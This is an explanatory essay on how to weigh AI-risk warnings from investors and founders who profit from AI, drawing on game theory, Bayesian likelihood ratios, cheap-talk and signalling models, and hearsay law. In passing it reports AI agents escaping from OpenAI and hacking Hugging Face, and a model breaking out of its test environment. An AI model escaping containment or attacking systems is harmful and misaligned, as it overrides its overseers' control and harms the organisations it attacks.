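Tallinn gave two further reasons for his policy. He can give away more when he is richer, and the world needs his donations more if AI progresses quickly. AI investments pay best when progress is fast, so they give a donor more money when it is needed most. Philanthropists call this strategy mission hedging. A donor worried about AI who held only property shares might find that AI had advanced quickly while his budget stayed the same.

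The strategy has produced substantial funding. Grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he said about half of his giving isn't included in those totals. Much larger sums may follow. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the seven founders' shares at about $99 billion before the company went public. If all the money they have pledged went to AI safety, it would cover philanthropic spending in that field at its 2024 rate for nearly 800 years.

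They haven't promised to do that, and Anthropic's share filing calls the pledge voluntary and revocable. Donors whose wealth comes from Anthropic may also be reluctant to fund the work that would hurt the company most, such as a campaign to stop the training of larger models. They can easily pay for research that Anthropic finds useful, but Tallinn thinks much other work is needed too.

Timing is a more serious problem. Tallinn admitted in the forum exchange that he often can't sell shares in private companies, and that his policy doesn't work very well if dangerous AI arrives very soon. Turning the money into safety work after he sells also takes time. The newsletter The Counterfactual argues that expanding existing fellowships and research groups won't be enough to use the coming AI fortunes well. The field is so small that even $10 billion could not expand it quickly.

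Suppose $1 of safety work today achieves as much as $5 will in five years, because the most useful opportunities will be gone. A stake that triples by then would buy only 60% as much safety as spending the money now, even ignoring the chance that extinction comes first. A stake that grows tenfold would buy twice as much, so waiting is worthwhile unless the chance of extinction in those five years is above 50%. Anthropic's first investors made far more than ten times their money, so waiting was probably right for them on this narrow comparison. Somebody who buys shares today, at a valuation of about $1 trillion, can't expect a similar return.

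Even a generous donation doesn't automatically cancel a harm. If a factory owner poisons a river and pays for a hospital, the people downstream can still object that nobody asked them. The donation defence depends heavily on the argument that the original investment did little harm because others would have made it anyway.

### Whether anyone can stop alone

AI companies say they can't slow down while their competitors race. *Artificially incautious* (2026), an Economist briefing whose text dates from July 2025, reports that Western and Chinese companies were all convinced that others would press ahead if they paused, and that many believed whoever reached superintelligence first would take most of the benefits. *The economics of superintelligence*, the Economist newsletter that introduced the briefing, describes AI pioneers who were nervous in private, but none felt able to slow down. Governments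 reason the same way. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause".

A simple game shows how this can trap people who would all prefer to go slowly. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. Success is worth 100 in total, which they split equally if they make the same choice. If only one races, the racer gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing is 5% if both slow down, 20% if one races and 25% if both race. Each cell shows A's expected payoff, then B's.

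| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 47.5, 47.5 | 16, 64 |
| A races | 64, 16 | 37.5, 37.5 |

If B slows down, A gets 64 by racing and 47.5 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 37.5 by racing and 16 by slowing down. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. So both race and get 37.5, although both could have had 47.5 by slowing down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is what people usually mean when they say no one can stop alone.

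But in these payoffs, a catastrophe is no worse than earning nothing. If the people running the companies expect it to kill them and everyone else, they should count it as a loss. Here are the payoffs if each company counts a catastrophe as a loss of 200, twice the value of the whole prize.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 37.5, 37.5 | −24, 24 |
| A races | 24, −24 | −12.5, −12.5 |

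Now A should slow down if B does, and race only if B races. Neither company gains by cheating on an agreement to go slowly if it trusts the other to keep it. With these probabilities, this holds whenever the loss is between 110 and 430. Above 430, slowing down is best whatever the other company does, which is in effect Olle Häggström's position. That threshold is only a little over four times the commercial prize, a low figure for the end of humanity.

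A company that fears extinction can still have a reason to race if it thinks a rival's victory would be more dangerous than its own. But every company can think its own victory would be the safer one. The tables leave this reason out by making the risk the same whoever races. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) analyses a more detailed game, in which two states compete to deploy a technology that endangers both, and examines how their willingness to cut corners depends on their technical knowledge, how much performance they must give up for safety, and how hostile they are to each other.

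Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, objects that racing behaviour doesn't prove that racing is in anyone's interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), she imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Seeing other cities pull theirs in is a poor reason to take the largest one into your own town square. Similarly, people who watch two companies race can't tell whether the first table or the second describes the game. Someone who assumes the first will think an agreement hopeless and may not try for one.

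The 80 to 20 split is also open to doubt. Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that having slightly worse AI is usually only a slight disadvantage for a country, like having slightly less stealthy aircraft. A small lead becomes decisive only in extreme scenarios, such as AI that improves itself overnight. If racing alone wins 55 rather than 80, A gets 44 by racing against a slow rival, less than the 47.5 it gets by slowing down too. An agreement can be attractive even without fear of catastrophe. Recursive self-improvement has made a decisive lead more plausible since Alexander wrote, but it also raises the risk of the race. Kenneth Rogoff, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, similarly argues in *The AI arms race is putting safety last* (2026) that winning will matter little if it creates hazards that no country can contain.

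The race gives companies a reason to want an agreement they can check. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes an open letter that asks the US government to support international work on the tools for a deliberate slowdown, since companies and countries would need to verify that the others were complying. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have since said they favour slowing down, which suggests they see their situation as closer to the second table.

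The race is a much weaker excuse for an outside investor than for an AI company. Amodei can argue that if Anthropic stops, a less careful company will take its place at the frontier. If Jones sells his AI shares, he loses some profit, but no AI company falls behind. He can only repeat the argument about replaceable money, that somebody else would own the shares. The race also doesn't stop investors from supporting rules that would bind every company, as Jones and Tallinn both do.

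### Logical consistency and moral justification

People can fear AI and fund it without contradicting themselves. AI shares can be a good investment at any probability of extinction, and a donor can reasonably want to be rich in the futures where AI moves fastest. Tallinn's policy has come closest to failing by its own standards, because he expects extinction within a few years unless people keep control of AI, and for a long time he couldn't sell his shares. Now that Anthropic is public, he should soon be able to. If he still expects extinction that soon, he has little reason to keep the shares for long rather than sell them and spend the money on safety.

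These investments are harder to justify morally, because the investor keeps the gains while everyone shares the risk. Jones probably does very little harm by buying listed shares, but he can't claim that it makes AI safer. Tallinn and Moskovitz have a better case, since they tried to make a company more careful and have given large sums to safety work. But they also lent their names to a new competitor at the frontier, and no one knows whether Anthropic has reduced the danger more than it has added to it by speeding up the race. Founders can be much less confident than investors that their part would have happened without them. Their case depends on whether their company is safer than its competitors, and on whether being safer is enough.

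Dai could decline without settling any of this. He gave up a fortune, and his refusal may not have slowed Anthropic at all, but he doesn't have to show that somebody else would have taken the same risk with other people's lives.

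## When a warning from someone with a stake counts as evidence

An investor can sincerely fear AI and fund it without contradicting himself, and still be wrong about the danger. His warning is evidence of danger only if he would be more likely to give it if the danger is real than if it isn't. We can't determine that just from knowing that he is honest or rich.

### The likelihood ratio

A warning's likelihood ratio is the probability of the warning if the danger is real, divided by its probability if the danger is not. Kaplow (2013) describes this ratio as how strongly information supports one hypothesis over another. Lempert (1977), in *Modeling Relevance*, used the same mathematics to explain when testimony should affect a jury's view of a defendant's guilt. As LessWrong's *Bayes' rule* explains, we multiply the odds we gave a claim before the evidence by the likelihood ratio to get the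 odds afterwards.

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% gives it odds of 1 to 9. If a warning is twice as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, hearing it raises the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. If the warning is equally likely either way, the estimate stays at 10%, however famous the speaker is.

An investor has a ratio of two if he would warn with a probability of 60% when the danger is real and 30% when it isn't. For an investor who worries about everything, those probabilities might be 98% and 95%, and his warning would raise the estimate from 10% to only 10.3%. New warnings from people with long records of concern are weak evidence for the same reason. Musk has warned about AI since 2014, so he would probably have agreed in September 2026 that it was moving too fast whatever his engineers had seen that summer. His latest warning therefore adds little to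 his early ones, which may have been farsighted.

A warning is more informative when it reflects a change of mind. In 2023 Amodei thought a pause would achieve little, but in 2026 he asked his industry to slow down. He has access to new models, and he would have been less likely to change his position if they had behaved well.

An investor's silence is also evidence. If the investor in the 60% and 30% example says nothing, the estimate should fall from 10% to about 6%. Anyone who worries more when investors give warnings has to worry a little less when they don't, but people who collect investor warnings seldom adjust for silence.

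Nobody can measure these probabilities for a real investor. The ratio is still useful because it raises the question of whether he would have said the same thing anyway. Economists and lawyers have thought a good deal about that question.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if listeners can't verify it and the speaker faces no direct penalty for lying, as Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* defines the term. An investor's statement that he believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe fits this definition almost perfectly, since nobody can check what he believes and no one will fine him if he really believes the chance is 1%.

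Cheap talk can still carry information. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a speaker who knows more than his listener and wants the listener to act somewhat differently than the listener would choose to. They showed that the speaker can credibly say only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that he can be more precise the closer his preferences are to the listener's.

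Suppose the danger from AI is a number from 0 to 100, every value is equally likely, and only the investor knows the true one. People want regulation to match the danger exactly, while the investor always wants it 10 points stricter. They don't take his numbers literally, because he would then add 10 to each. But they can believe him about whether the danger is above or below 30. If he says "below", they set regulation at 15, the middle of that range, and if he says "above", they set it at 65. When the danger is exactly 30, he wants regulation at 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. If the danger is lower he prefers 15, and if it is higher he prefers 65, so he has no reason to lie.

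If an investor wants regulation only 5 points stricter than the public does, he can credibly distinguish three ranges of danger, divided at about 13 and 47. If he wants it 25 points stricter, nothing he says is credible. The top range is always the widest, so a speaker suspected of exaggerating can be precise about small dangers but only vague about large ones. An investor who wants less regulation than the public has the opposite problem. People will discount his reassurances but can believe his warnings.

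According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture *Cheap Talk*, talk can reveal everything when speaker and listener want the same thing, but conveys no information when their interests are completely opposed. An investor wants to survive as much as anyone, so his interests are close to the public's on whether AI will kill everyone. His interests may be nearly opposed to the public's on whether a new rule should apply to his company or only to its competitors. A listener should not trust him equally on both questions, even if he discusses them in the same interview.

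People also dislike lying even when it carries no penalty, as Kartik notes, so talk may be more honest than the simplest models predict. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) surveys experiments in which messages have no direct effect on anyone's payoff but can still connect decisions to private information. Kartik (2003) also points out, in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, that people usually communicate in several ways at once, and misstatements are penalized in only some of them. A founder risks much more by misleading buyers in a share prospectus than by exaggerating on a podcast.

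### Costly signals

If warnings are easy to give, an outsider can look for actions that would be too burdensome for somebody who didn't mean what they said. The standard account is Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which explains how education could help an employer identify good workers even if it taught them nothing.

In Spence's example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive ones are worth 2. A given amount of education costs the less productive workers twice as much, in effort as well as money. Say the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The education would cost a less productive worker 1.5, leaving him 0.5, so he does better to skip it and take the 1. It would cost a more productive worker only 0.75, leaving her 1.25, so she gets educated. The employer can then tell them apart. This works for any requirement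 between 1 and 2 units.

If education cost both groups the same, however expensive it was, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Joel Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007) calls this outcome, in which every type of sender gives the same signal, pooling. It calls the outcome separating when different types give different signals.

An investor's warning mostly fails Spence's test. Giving an interview takes an afternoon and may annoy founders enough to lose him a place in the next funding round, but the same is true of an investor who doesn't believe what he says. Spence also counts psychic costs, and a frightened investor may find keeping quiet harder than an unconcerned one finds inventing a fear. But once most chief executives routinely warn about AI, we can infer little about any one of them even from this difference.

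Critics who say they would believe an investor if he sold his shares are asking for a weaker signal than they think. In the earlier example, where a $100 stake triples if humanity survives, choosing cash gives up $198 of expected value for someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1%, and $180 for someone who thinks it is 10%. The more worried investor gives up nearly as much, so few people at either level of worry would choose cash. Leaving a job before valuable shares vest, as Coxon did, better distinguishes worried people from others if the worried people expect the world to end soon, because they expect less time to enjoy the money.

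Spence was writing about job seekers, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for telling the truth. Famous investors can build one. Jones's clients pay for his judgement of risk, and they would leave if he raised a false alarm about the stock market every month. But they are unlikely to punish him for a 20-year forecast of mass death, because most of them will never be able to judge its accuracy.

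### Statements against interest

Courts face a similar problem with hearsay, when a witness repeats what somebody else said. American federal courts normally exclude it, but they admit statements against the original speaker's interest if that speaker can't testify. Under Rule 804(b)(3) in U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence*, the statement must have been so contrary to the speaker's financial or property interests, or so likely to expose him to legal liability, that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. The drafting committee reasoned in its notes, in U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), that people don't make statements that damage themselves "unless satisfied for good reason that they are true".

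Few investor warnings would meet this standard. Jones's interview in May 2025 did him no obvious financial harm. If governments followed Amodei's advice, they would restrict both Anthropic and its rivals, which could raise or lower Anthropic's profits. Tallinn came closest when he praised the decision to keep one of Anthropic's best models from the public.

A warning's value as evidence depends as much on its setting as on its words. The committee observed that a prisoner who confesses and implicates someone else may be trying to win favour with the authorities, whereas the same confession to an acquaintance would easily qualify. By that reasoning, a founder's fears deserve more credit when he tells them to a friend than when he tells them to a Senate committee. Coxon says he heard executives express such fears in private, but outsiders have only his word for it.

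The Supreme Court narrowed the exception in a drug case, *Williamson v. United States* (1994, available on FindLaw). Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car driven by Reginald Harris, who admitted transporting it and said it belonged to a man named Williamson. The Court held that the exception covers only the remarks that damaged Harris himself, not the others he made alongside them. Justice O'Connor reasoned that a liar can be very convincing when he surrounds a false statement with true ones, above all true ones that incriminate him. Harris soon admitted that some of what he first told the police was false.

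A founder might say that AI could kill everyone and that his company is the one careful enough to build it. The warning may deserve extra trust because it could frighten customers or invite regulation. Listeners easily extend that trust to the claim about his company, though that claim deserves no extra trust.

The drafters also wanted to include statements that expose the speaker to "hatred, ridicule, or disgrace". A House committee removed this category because it considered such statements too unreliable. An outsider judging AI warnings needn't be as strict as a court, and somebody who talked about killer AI in 2014 risked looking foolish. That risk has shrunk now that the heads of the leading companies say similar things.

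Even a perfect test of sincerity would show only what an investor believes, not whether he is in a position to know.

### Goldman's tests

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that might help a layperson decide which expert to trust: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of the experts' ability, their interests and biases, and their track records.

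An outsider often can't judge an expert's arguments directly, because they depend on facts that only other experts can check, but he can watch how the experts debate. Goldman thinks that if one side answers every objection and the other never does, this is some sign that the first side has more expertise, though he warns that a polished speaker can seem better informed than he is. Neither Jones nor Jensen has explained in any detail how the deaths would come about, so outsiders have little debate to watch. Amodei and Pachocki have published their reasons in enough detail for critics to attack, but Amodei has yet to give a good answer on whether a year or two of careful work would be enough.

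Credentials help less than they seem to. Goldman points out that they ultimately reflect agreement with the people who award them. Clients who trust Jones with billions of dollars are vouching for his skill with money. Amodei and Pachocki earned their standing by building AI models, which makes them good witnesses to what those models can do. No profession trains or certifies people to predict whether AI will kill billions. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts are prone to much the same biases. This is a good reason to distrust anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction, but it gives little reason to doubt an engineer who reports that a model broke out of its test environment.

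Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with research on new cancer drugs. Studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies funded by drug companies. If the two groups studied similar drugs, an outsider should take a company's good news with some scepticism and its bad news very seriously. A drug company clearly prefers favourable conclusions, but people disagree about whether warnings serve AI investors' interests, since a frightening statement might drive customers away or might make the product sound powerful.

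Goldman worries even more about biases that a whole field shares. If researchers habitually overstate their evidence to attract funding, an outsider who asks ten of them will hear the same exaggeration from each. AI safety researchers are open to this suspicion because much of their funding comes from donors who already fear AI, including Tallinn and Moskovitz. Researchers who build more capable models are instead tempted to conclude that the risks are manageable.

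Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an astronomer can work that out today, but on the day anyone there can see whether it was right. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if we can't follow how they do it.

Some forecasts about AI, such as Amodei's about a swarm of agents taking over the internet, can be checked this way within a year. A forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe within 20 years is far harder to score. If the 20 years pass without a catastrophe, someone who said 10% will have given that outcome a probability of 90%, and someone who said 1% will have given it 99%, so two decades of evidence would favour the optimist by a ratio of only 1.1. Jones's success in 1987 can't substitute for such a check, because it was one prediction,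 about a different subject, in a business where many people make predictions and we remember the ones who were right.

### First-hand knowledge

Some people with large stakes know things the public doesn't. Chief executives see how unreleased models behave months before anyone outside the company, and they know whether a safety test failed. Investors in a private funding round may learn how much a company plans to spend on computing power, because they are being asked to pay for it. Board members and observers can hear about the staff's worries. Moskovitz was in that position at Anthropic, and Tallinn was at DeepMind.

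Jones has never said that he had this kind of access. He was valuable as a witness, because without him the public would probably not have learned that four developers had argued for such a frightening proposition. But once we account for the developers' views, his own alarm adds very little evidence.

Goldman proves a general version of this point. Suppose the developers have warned Jones, and he is 80% likely to repeat the warning whether they are right or wrong. The likelihood ratio of his repetition is then one, so it adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". To add evidence of his own, Jones would have to be more likely to agree with the developers when they are right than when they are wrong. He could do this by thinking of objections they had missed and checking whether those objections hold. But he says he is no tech expert, so he is badly placed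 to do that.

Hearsay law treats reports about reports similarly. Under Rule 805, each report must separately qualify for an exception. The developers' words might qualify as statements against interest, since they were describing their own products as potentially lethal. Jones lost nothing by repeating them, so his report would have to qualify on other grounds.

### Ten warnings or one

Independent warnings are stronger evidence than repeated ones, and the difference grows quickly with the number of warnings. Suppose each warning is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and we start with a 10% probability that the danger is real. If the warnings are independent, given whether the danger is real, we multiply the odds by 1.2 for each one. If they all repeat the same source, we multiply only once.

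| Number of warnings | Estimate if they are independent | Estimate if they repeat one source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 5 | 22% | 12% |
| 10 | 41% | 12% |
| 20 | 81% | 12% |

Ten independent warnings with a ratio of 1.2 each multiply the odds by about 6.2 (1.2^10). Real cases usually fall between the two columns. If the first warning has a ratio of 1.2 and the next nine have ratios of only 1.05, the estimate is about 17%. Small errors in the ratio also compound. No one can tell a ratio of 1.1 from 1.2 by listening to an interview, yet over ten independent warnings a ratio of 1.1 gives an estimate of 22%, while 1.2 gives 41%.

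Investors who warn about AI are not independent of one another. Several have backed or worked at the same companies, and some repeat figures they heard from others. In September 2026, several were also reacting to the same attack on Hugging Face.

People can influence each other and still contribute evidence of their own. When Musk agreed with Amodei within hours and gave no reasons, he added almost no evidence. Altman's agreement was more informative, because the agents had escaped from his own company and he said that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of AI for weeks. If his staff had found Amodei's fears exaggerated, he would have had grounds to disagree. METR's work at Anthropic is even better evidence on the narrower question of speed, because its researchers looked at internal data and could have reported that nothing had accelerated.

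### The warnings nobody hears

Journalists have much more reason to report that a billionaire fears extinction than that another doesn't. Suppose 1,000 people have large stakes in AI, and 60 of them would warn the public if the danger were real, but only 30 if it weren't. Someone who could count all the warnings would learn a lot. But a newspaper reader who sees only the ten most dramatic ones would see ten in either case, so having read ten warnings is no evidence that the danger is real.

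Selection also affects which parts of a single story get repeated. Most retellings of Jones's story leave out the audience's disagreement. Coxon's resignation post spread very widely, and a post from a contented Anthropic employee probably would not have.

Some investors are reassuring about AI. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm has backed many AI companies, argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that the fear of AI deciding to kill humanity rests on a mistake about what AI is. He has a stake too, and anyone who counts Jones's warning as evidence should apply the same rules to Andreessen's reassurance.

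Some investors may also have kept quiet about their worries to protect their holdings. We don't know whether more frightened investors or more calm ones are missing from the record. An anonymous survey of every large AI investor, using the same question for all of them, would help much more than another interview.

### Speed, danger and policy

In one television appearance, Jones claimed that AI was improving rapidly and that it might kill a great many people. He later called for watermarks and a commission. Listeners would do better to judge each claim separately, as the Supreme Court did with Harris's confession, than to accept or reject them all together, as they tend to do.

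| Claim | What an insider may know at first hand | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| AI is progressing fast | Results from unreleased models, spending plans | Benchmarks, and the models once they are public |
| The progress is dangerous | Accidents, failed safety tests, fears among staff | Published incidents and independent evaluations |
| A particular policy is right | What would slow his own company down | How similar laws have worked, and who would gain |

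Insiders' warnings are strongest as evidence of how fast AI is progressing, because insiders see the next model early and the public soon finds out whether they were telling the truth. Insiders may also know about dangerous accidents that nobody else has heard of. But predicting the death of billions from an accident takes a long inference about systems that don't exist yet, and no company has data on those.

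Having a stake in AI teaches someone very little about policy, apart from which rules a company could comply with. People who agree about the danger still disagree about what to do. Tallinn wants to stop training new models, while Amodei wants to slow it down and keep ahead of China. A lawmaker could believe everything they say about the risk and still not know which of them to follow. Watermarks, one of Jones's proposals, might reduce fraud but would do nothing to stop an AI agent that hacks computers.

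### Judging the argument alone

We can often avoid these difficulties by judging an argument without regard to who makes it. If dangerous systems will arrive in 16 months and safety work needs 24, the work will be eight months late, whether the person making the argument owns a billion dollars of Anthropic shares or none. A mistake in Amodei's reasoning would still be a mistake if he gave all his money away. Critics who reply to an argument by naming the speaker's investments usually haven't answered it.

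The subtraction is easy, but the 16 and the 24 need sources. Pachocki's forecast depends on OpenAI's internal results, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's estimate. Outsiders can't judge such claims on their merits, so they must consider how much the speaker knows and how likely the speaker is to report it accurately.

People judging a warning also have to consider what the speaker might be leaving out. Kartik contrasts cheap talk with communication in which speakers can't lie but can withhold information. A company that published only true results could still mislead people by choosing which ones to publish. The argument alone would give readers no reason to suspect this, but if they knew the company's interests, they would know which results to ask for.

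OpenAI could make Pachocki's interests matter less by releasing more of his evidence. Until it does, outsiders judging whether he is right must also consider what OpenAI stands to gain if they believe him.

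## The case that the warnings are marketing, lobbying or imitation

Critics have several theories about why people warn about their own investments. Some say that fear sells AI, and others say that it leads to laws that keep competitors out. A more charitable theory is that investors sincerely repeat what everyone around them is saying. We can test these theories against what AI companies and investors have said, when they said it, and which laws they supported.

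### Fear as advertising

The idea that frightening talk helps sell technology owes a lot to Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech. In 2021 he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its product and only disputes whether the result will be good. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term with an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, in which investors back Meta because they believe its exaggerated claims about how well it can make people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta can control minds is therefore repeating the sales pitch.

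Vinsel was mostly complaining about academics and journalists, who had nothing to sell. Vice made his idea more cynical in a podcast episode about AI, describing stories of technology ruining us all as "what people tell you when they're selling something". Many people reacted this way to the warnings of September 2026. John Strand, who owns a computer security firm, told TechRadar for *Pacing The Frontier* that he had been inclined to think the calls for a slowdown were "purely performative", but then decided it hardly mattered because the United States and China would both press on anyway.

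The timing fits the marketing theory. Amodei published his September essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and, as Karpf points out, boasting of a $30 trillion market for its products. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. However, Anthropic has been raising money or selling models for most of its existence, so a warning in almost any month would have coincided with one or the other.

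The content of the warnings fits the marketing explanation less well. When OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face, they demonstrated their abilities, but they also showed banks and hospitals that OpenAI had lost control of them. Semafor reported that Altman said on a podcast it was the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally". A company that only wanted to look powerful could publicize something like Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which impressed people without suggesting that Anthropic's models might attack them.

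Some people who make money from AI think the warnings are terrible marketing. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained on the *All-In* podcast that Amodei was turning the public against AI, making business harder and encouraging opposition to data centres. Amodei replied that he doubted he or any other AI leader was the main cause of the public's mistrust, and that he thought the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they hadn't yet delivered the benefits they had promised (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

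Amodei's reply weakens his credibility. If Baker is right, the warnings lose Anthropic customers and goodwill, which makes them more believable. But if they hardly affect public opinion, as Amodei says, he has little to lose by making them and could do so without meaning them.

The warnings could also attract employees even if they repel voters. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) suggested that Anthropic's campaign for regulation may help it recruit researchers who put safety first. A few dozen excellent researchers can matter more to an AI company than the opinion of a million people who would never buy its products. Marketing is therefore a more plausible explanation if the warnings are aimed at future staff rather than the public.

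Vinsel's criticism also depends on the technology being less powerful than its sellers claim. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* reports that he complained in 2024 that researchers prefer to study hyped technologies few people use yet, rather than those already causing harm. That complaint fit much of the writing about rogue AI in 2021. It no longer fits warnings about cyberattacks, since AI agents have broken into a real company, but it could still apply to warnings about extinction.

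One recent statement by Altman reads as both a warning and an advertisement. On 30 November 2026 he wrote on X that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". In the accompanying blog post, he listed AI's benefits and called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, wished sarcastically that somebody were in a position to do something about it. Advertisers rarely ask for a limit on how good their product can be, but describing superintelligence as powerful enough to need one also flatters what OpenAI hopes to build.

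### Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen gave the best-known version of the lobbying theory in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed it from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had noticed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on selling alcohol, Baptists because they thought drinking was wrong and bootleggers because they made more money when legal shops were closed. In Andreessen's version, as SiliconANGLE (2023) explains, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI will destroy the world, while the bootleggers take advantage of the panic. By bootleggers he meant chief executives who would profit from rules that protected them from start-ups and free, openly available models.

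Andreessen said he would not normally question people's motives, but he did so here because he thought the Baptists had no testable hypothesis. This was a fair complaint about many warnings in 2023, though Amodei has since made at least one forecast, about a botnet, that will be easy to check.

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that rules end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner accused Anthropic of making it harder for other companies to follow it, by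 endorsing disclosure laws, new liability costs and limits on exports of AI chips.

Regulation can favour large companies even if the same rules apply to every company. Suppose a law costs each AI company $5 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, so the law would cost it less than 0.01% of its revenue. A start-up with revenue of $100 million would lose 5%.

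Anthropic's answer, which Amodei gave in August, is that it tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, usually by exempting firms with low revenue or low spending on training. If the law in the example exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, the start-up would pay nothing. But a competitor with $600 million, just big enough to become a threat to Anthropic, would still lose about 0.8%, roughly a hundred times Anthropic's share.

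The main disputes over AI laws do not all point the same way.

| Measure | Anthropic | Others | Who bears most of the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs | OpenAI against, Musk for | Developers spending over $100 million to train a model |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025, rejected) | Against | Andreessen's firm for | No AI company, since it would have removed burdens |
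| California's SB 53 (2025, in force) | For | OpenAI willing to live with it | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Limits on chip exports | For | Nvidia against | Chip makers and Chinese AI developers |

Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The law makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reports that Amodei asked for a similar federal standard in 2025, when he opposed the ban on state laws. These rules burden Anthropic and a few equally rich rivals, so supporting them would be a strange way to crush start-ups. But the rules are also fairly mild, and Anthropic was already publishing much of what they require, so it could support them with little extra effort while its less open competitors had to catch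 up.

Limits on chip exports are a better example for Sacks. Anthropic sells no chips and competes with Chinese developers who want them, so the limits hurt its rivals and do it almost no harm. Amodei defends the limits on national security grounds. He could be entirely sincere, but his support is very weak evidence of his motives, because we would expect it whether he was sincere or protecting Anthropic's business.

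OpenAI's record also looks self-interested. Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license powerful models, and a year later OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which could have exposed it to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules. That position is reasonable, but it is also convenient for the company because Congress isn't passing any.

Karpf objects more generally that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can drop them when they get in its way. He is particularly unimpressed by evaluators who work inside AI companies. Banks accept resident supervisors because governments require it and can fine them heavily. Evaluators without that backing, he argues, will sooner or later apply for jobs at the company they are meant to check, where staff earn perhaps five times as much. He compares the arrangement to the accounting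 firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. He distrusts Anthropic as Sacks does, but he wants government enforcement, the opposite of Sacks's policy.

Sacks has softened one part of his charge. In March 2026 he still objected to what he called a "permissioning regime", in which companies would need Washington's approval to release models or sell chips. But he allowed that Anthropic might want it for ideological reasons (a Baptist's motive, in Andreessen's terms) rather than to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026).

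An Axios report from October suggests that AI executives can fear a catastrophe and also try to use it to influence the law. Axios found that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can’t Fire*, citing Decrypt's account, adds that the executives thought no regulation could pass yet but wanted to shape the rules that politicians would turn to after a catastrophe. OpenAI replied that its exercises cover many scenarios and that it treats none as inevitable. The private planning suggests that the fear is real, since people rarely plan in private for a disaster they invented to impress customers. But the executives were also planning to influence the law, which is what Sacks and Karpf suspect them of.

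### Telling the companies to slow down themselves

When Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown in September 2026, Sacks told them to go ahead. He had left his White House post in March but still chaired the president's council of science advisers. The easiest way to avoid superintelligence, he wrote, was "for you to agree not to build it". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he rejected everything they wanted alongside the slowdown. He told them to stop asking the government to suspend competition law so they could "form a cartel", and to stop seeking an approval process that would replace product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products do.

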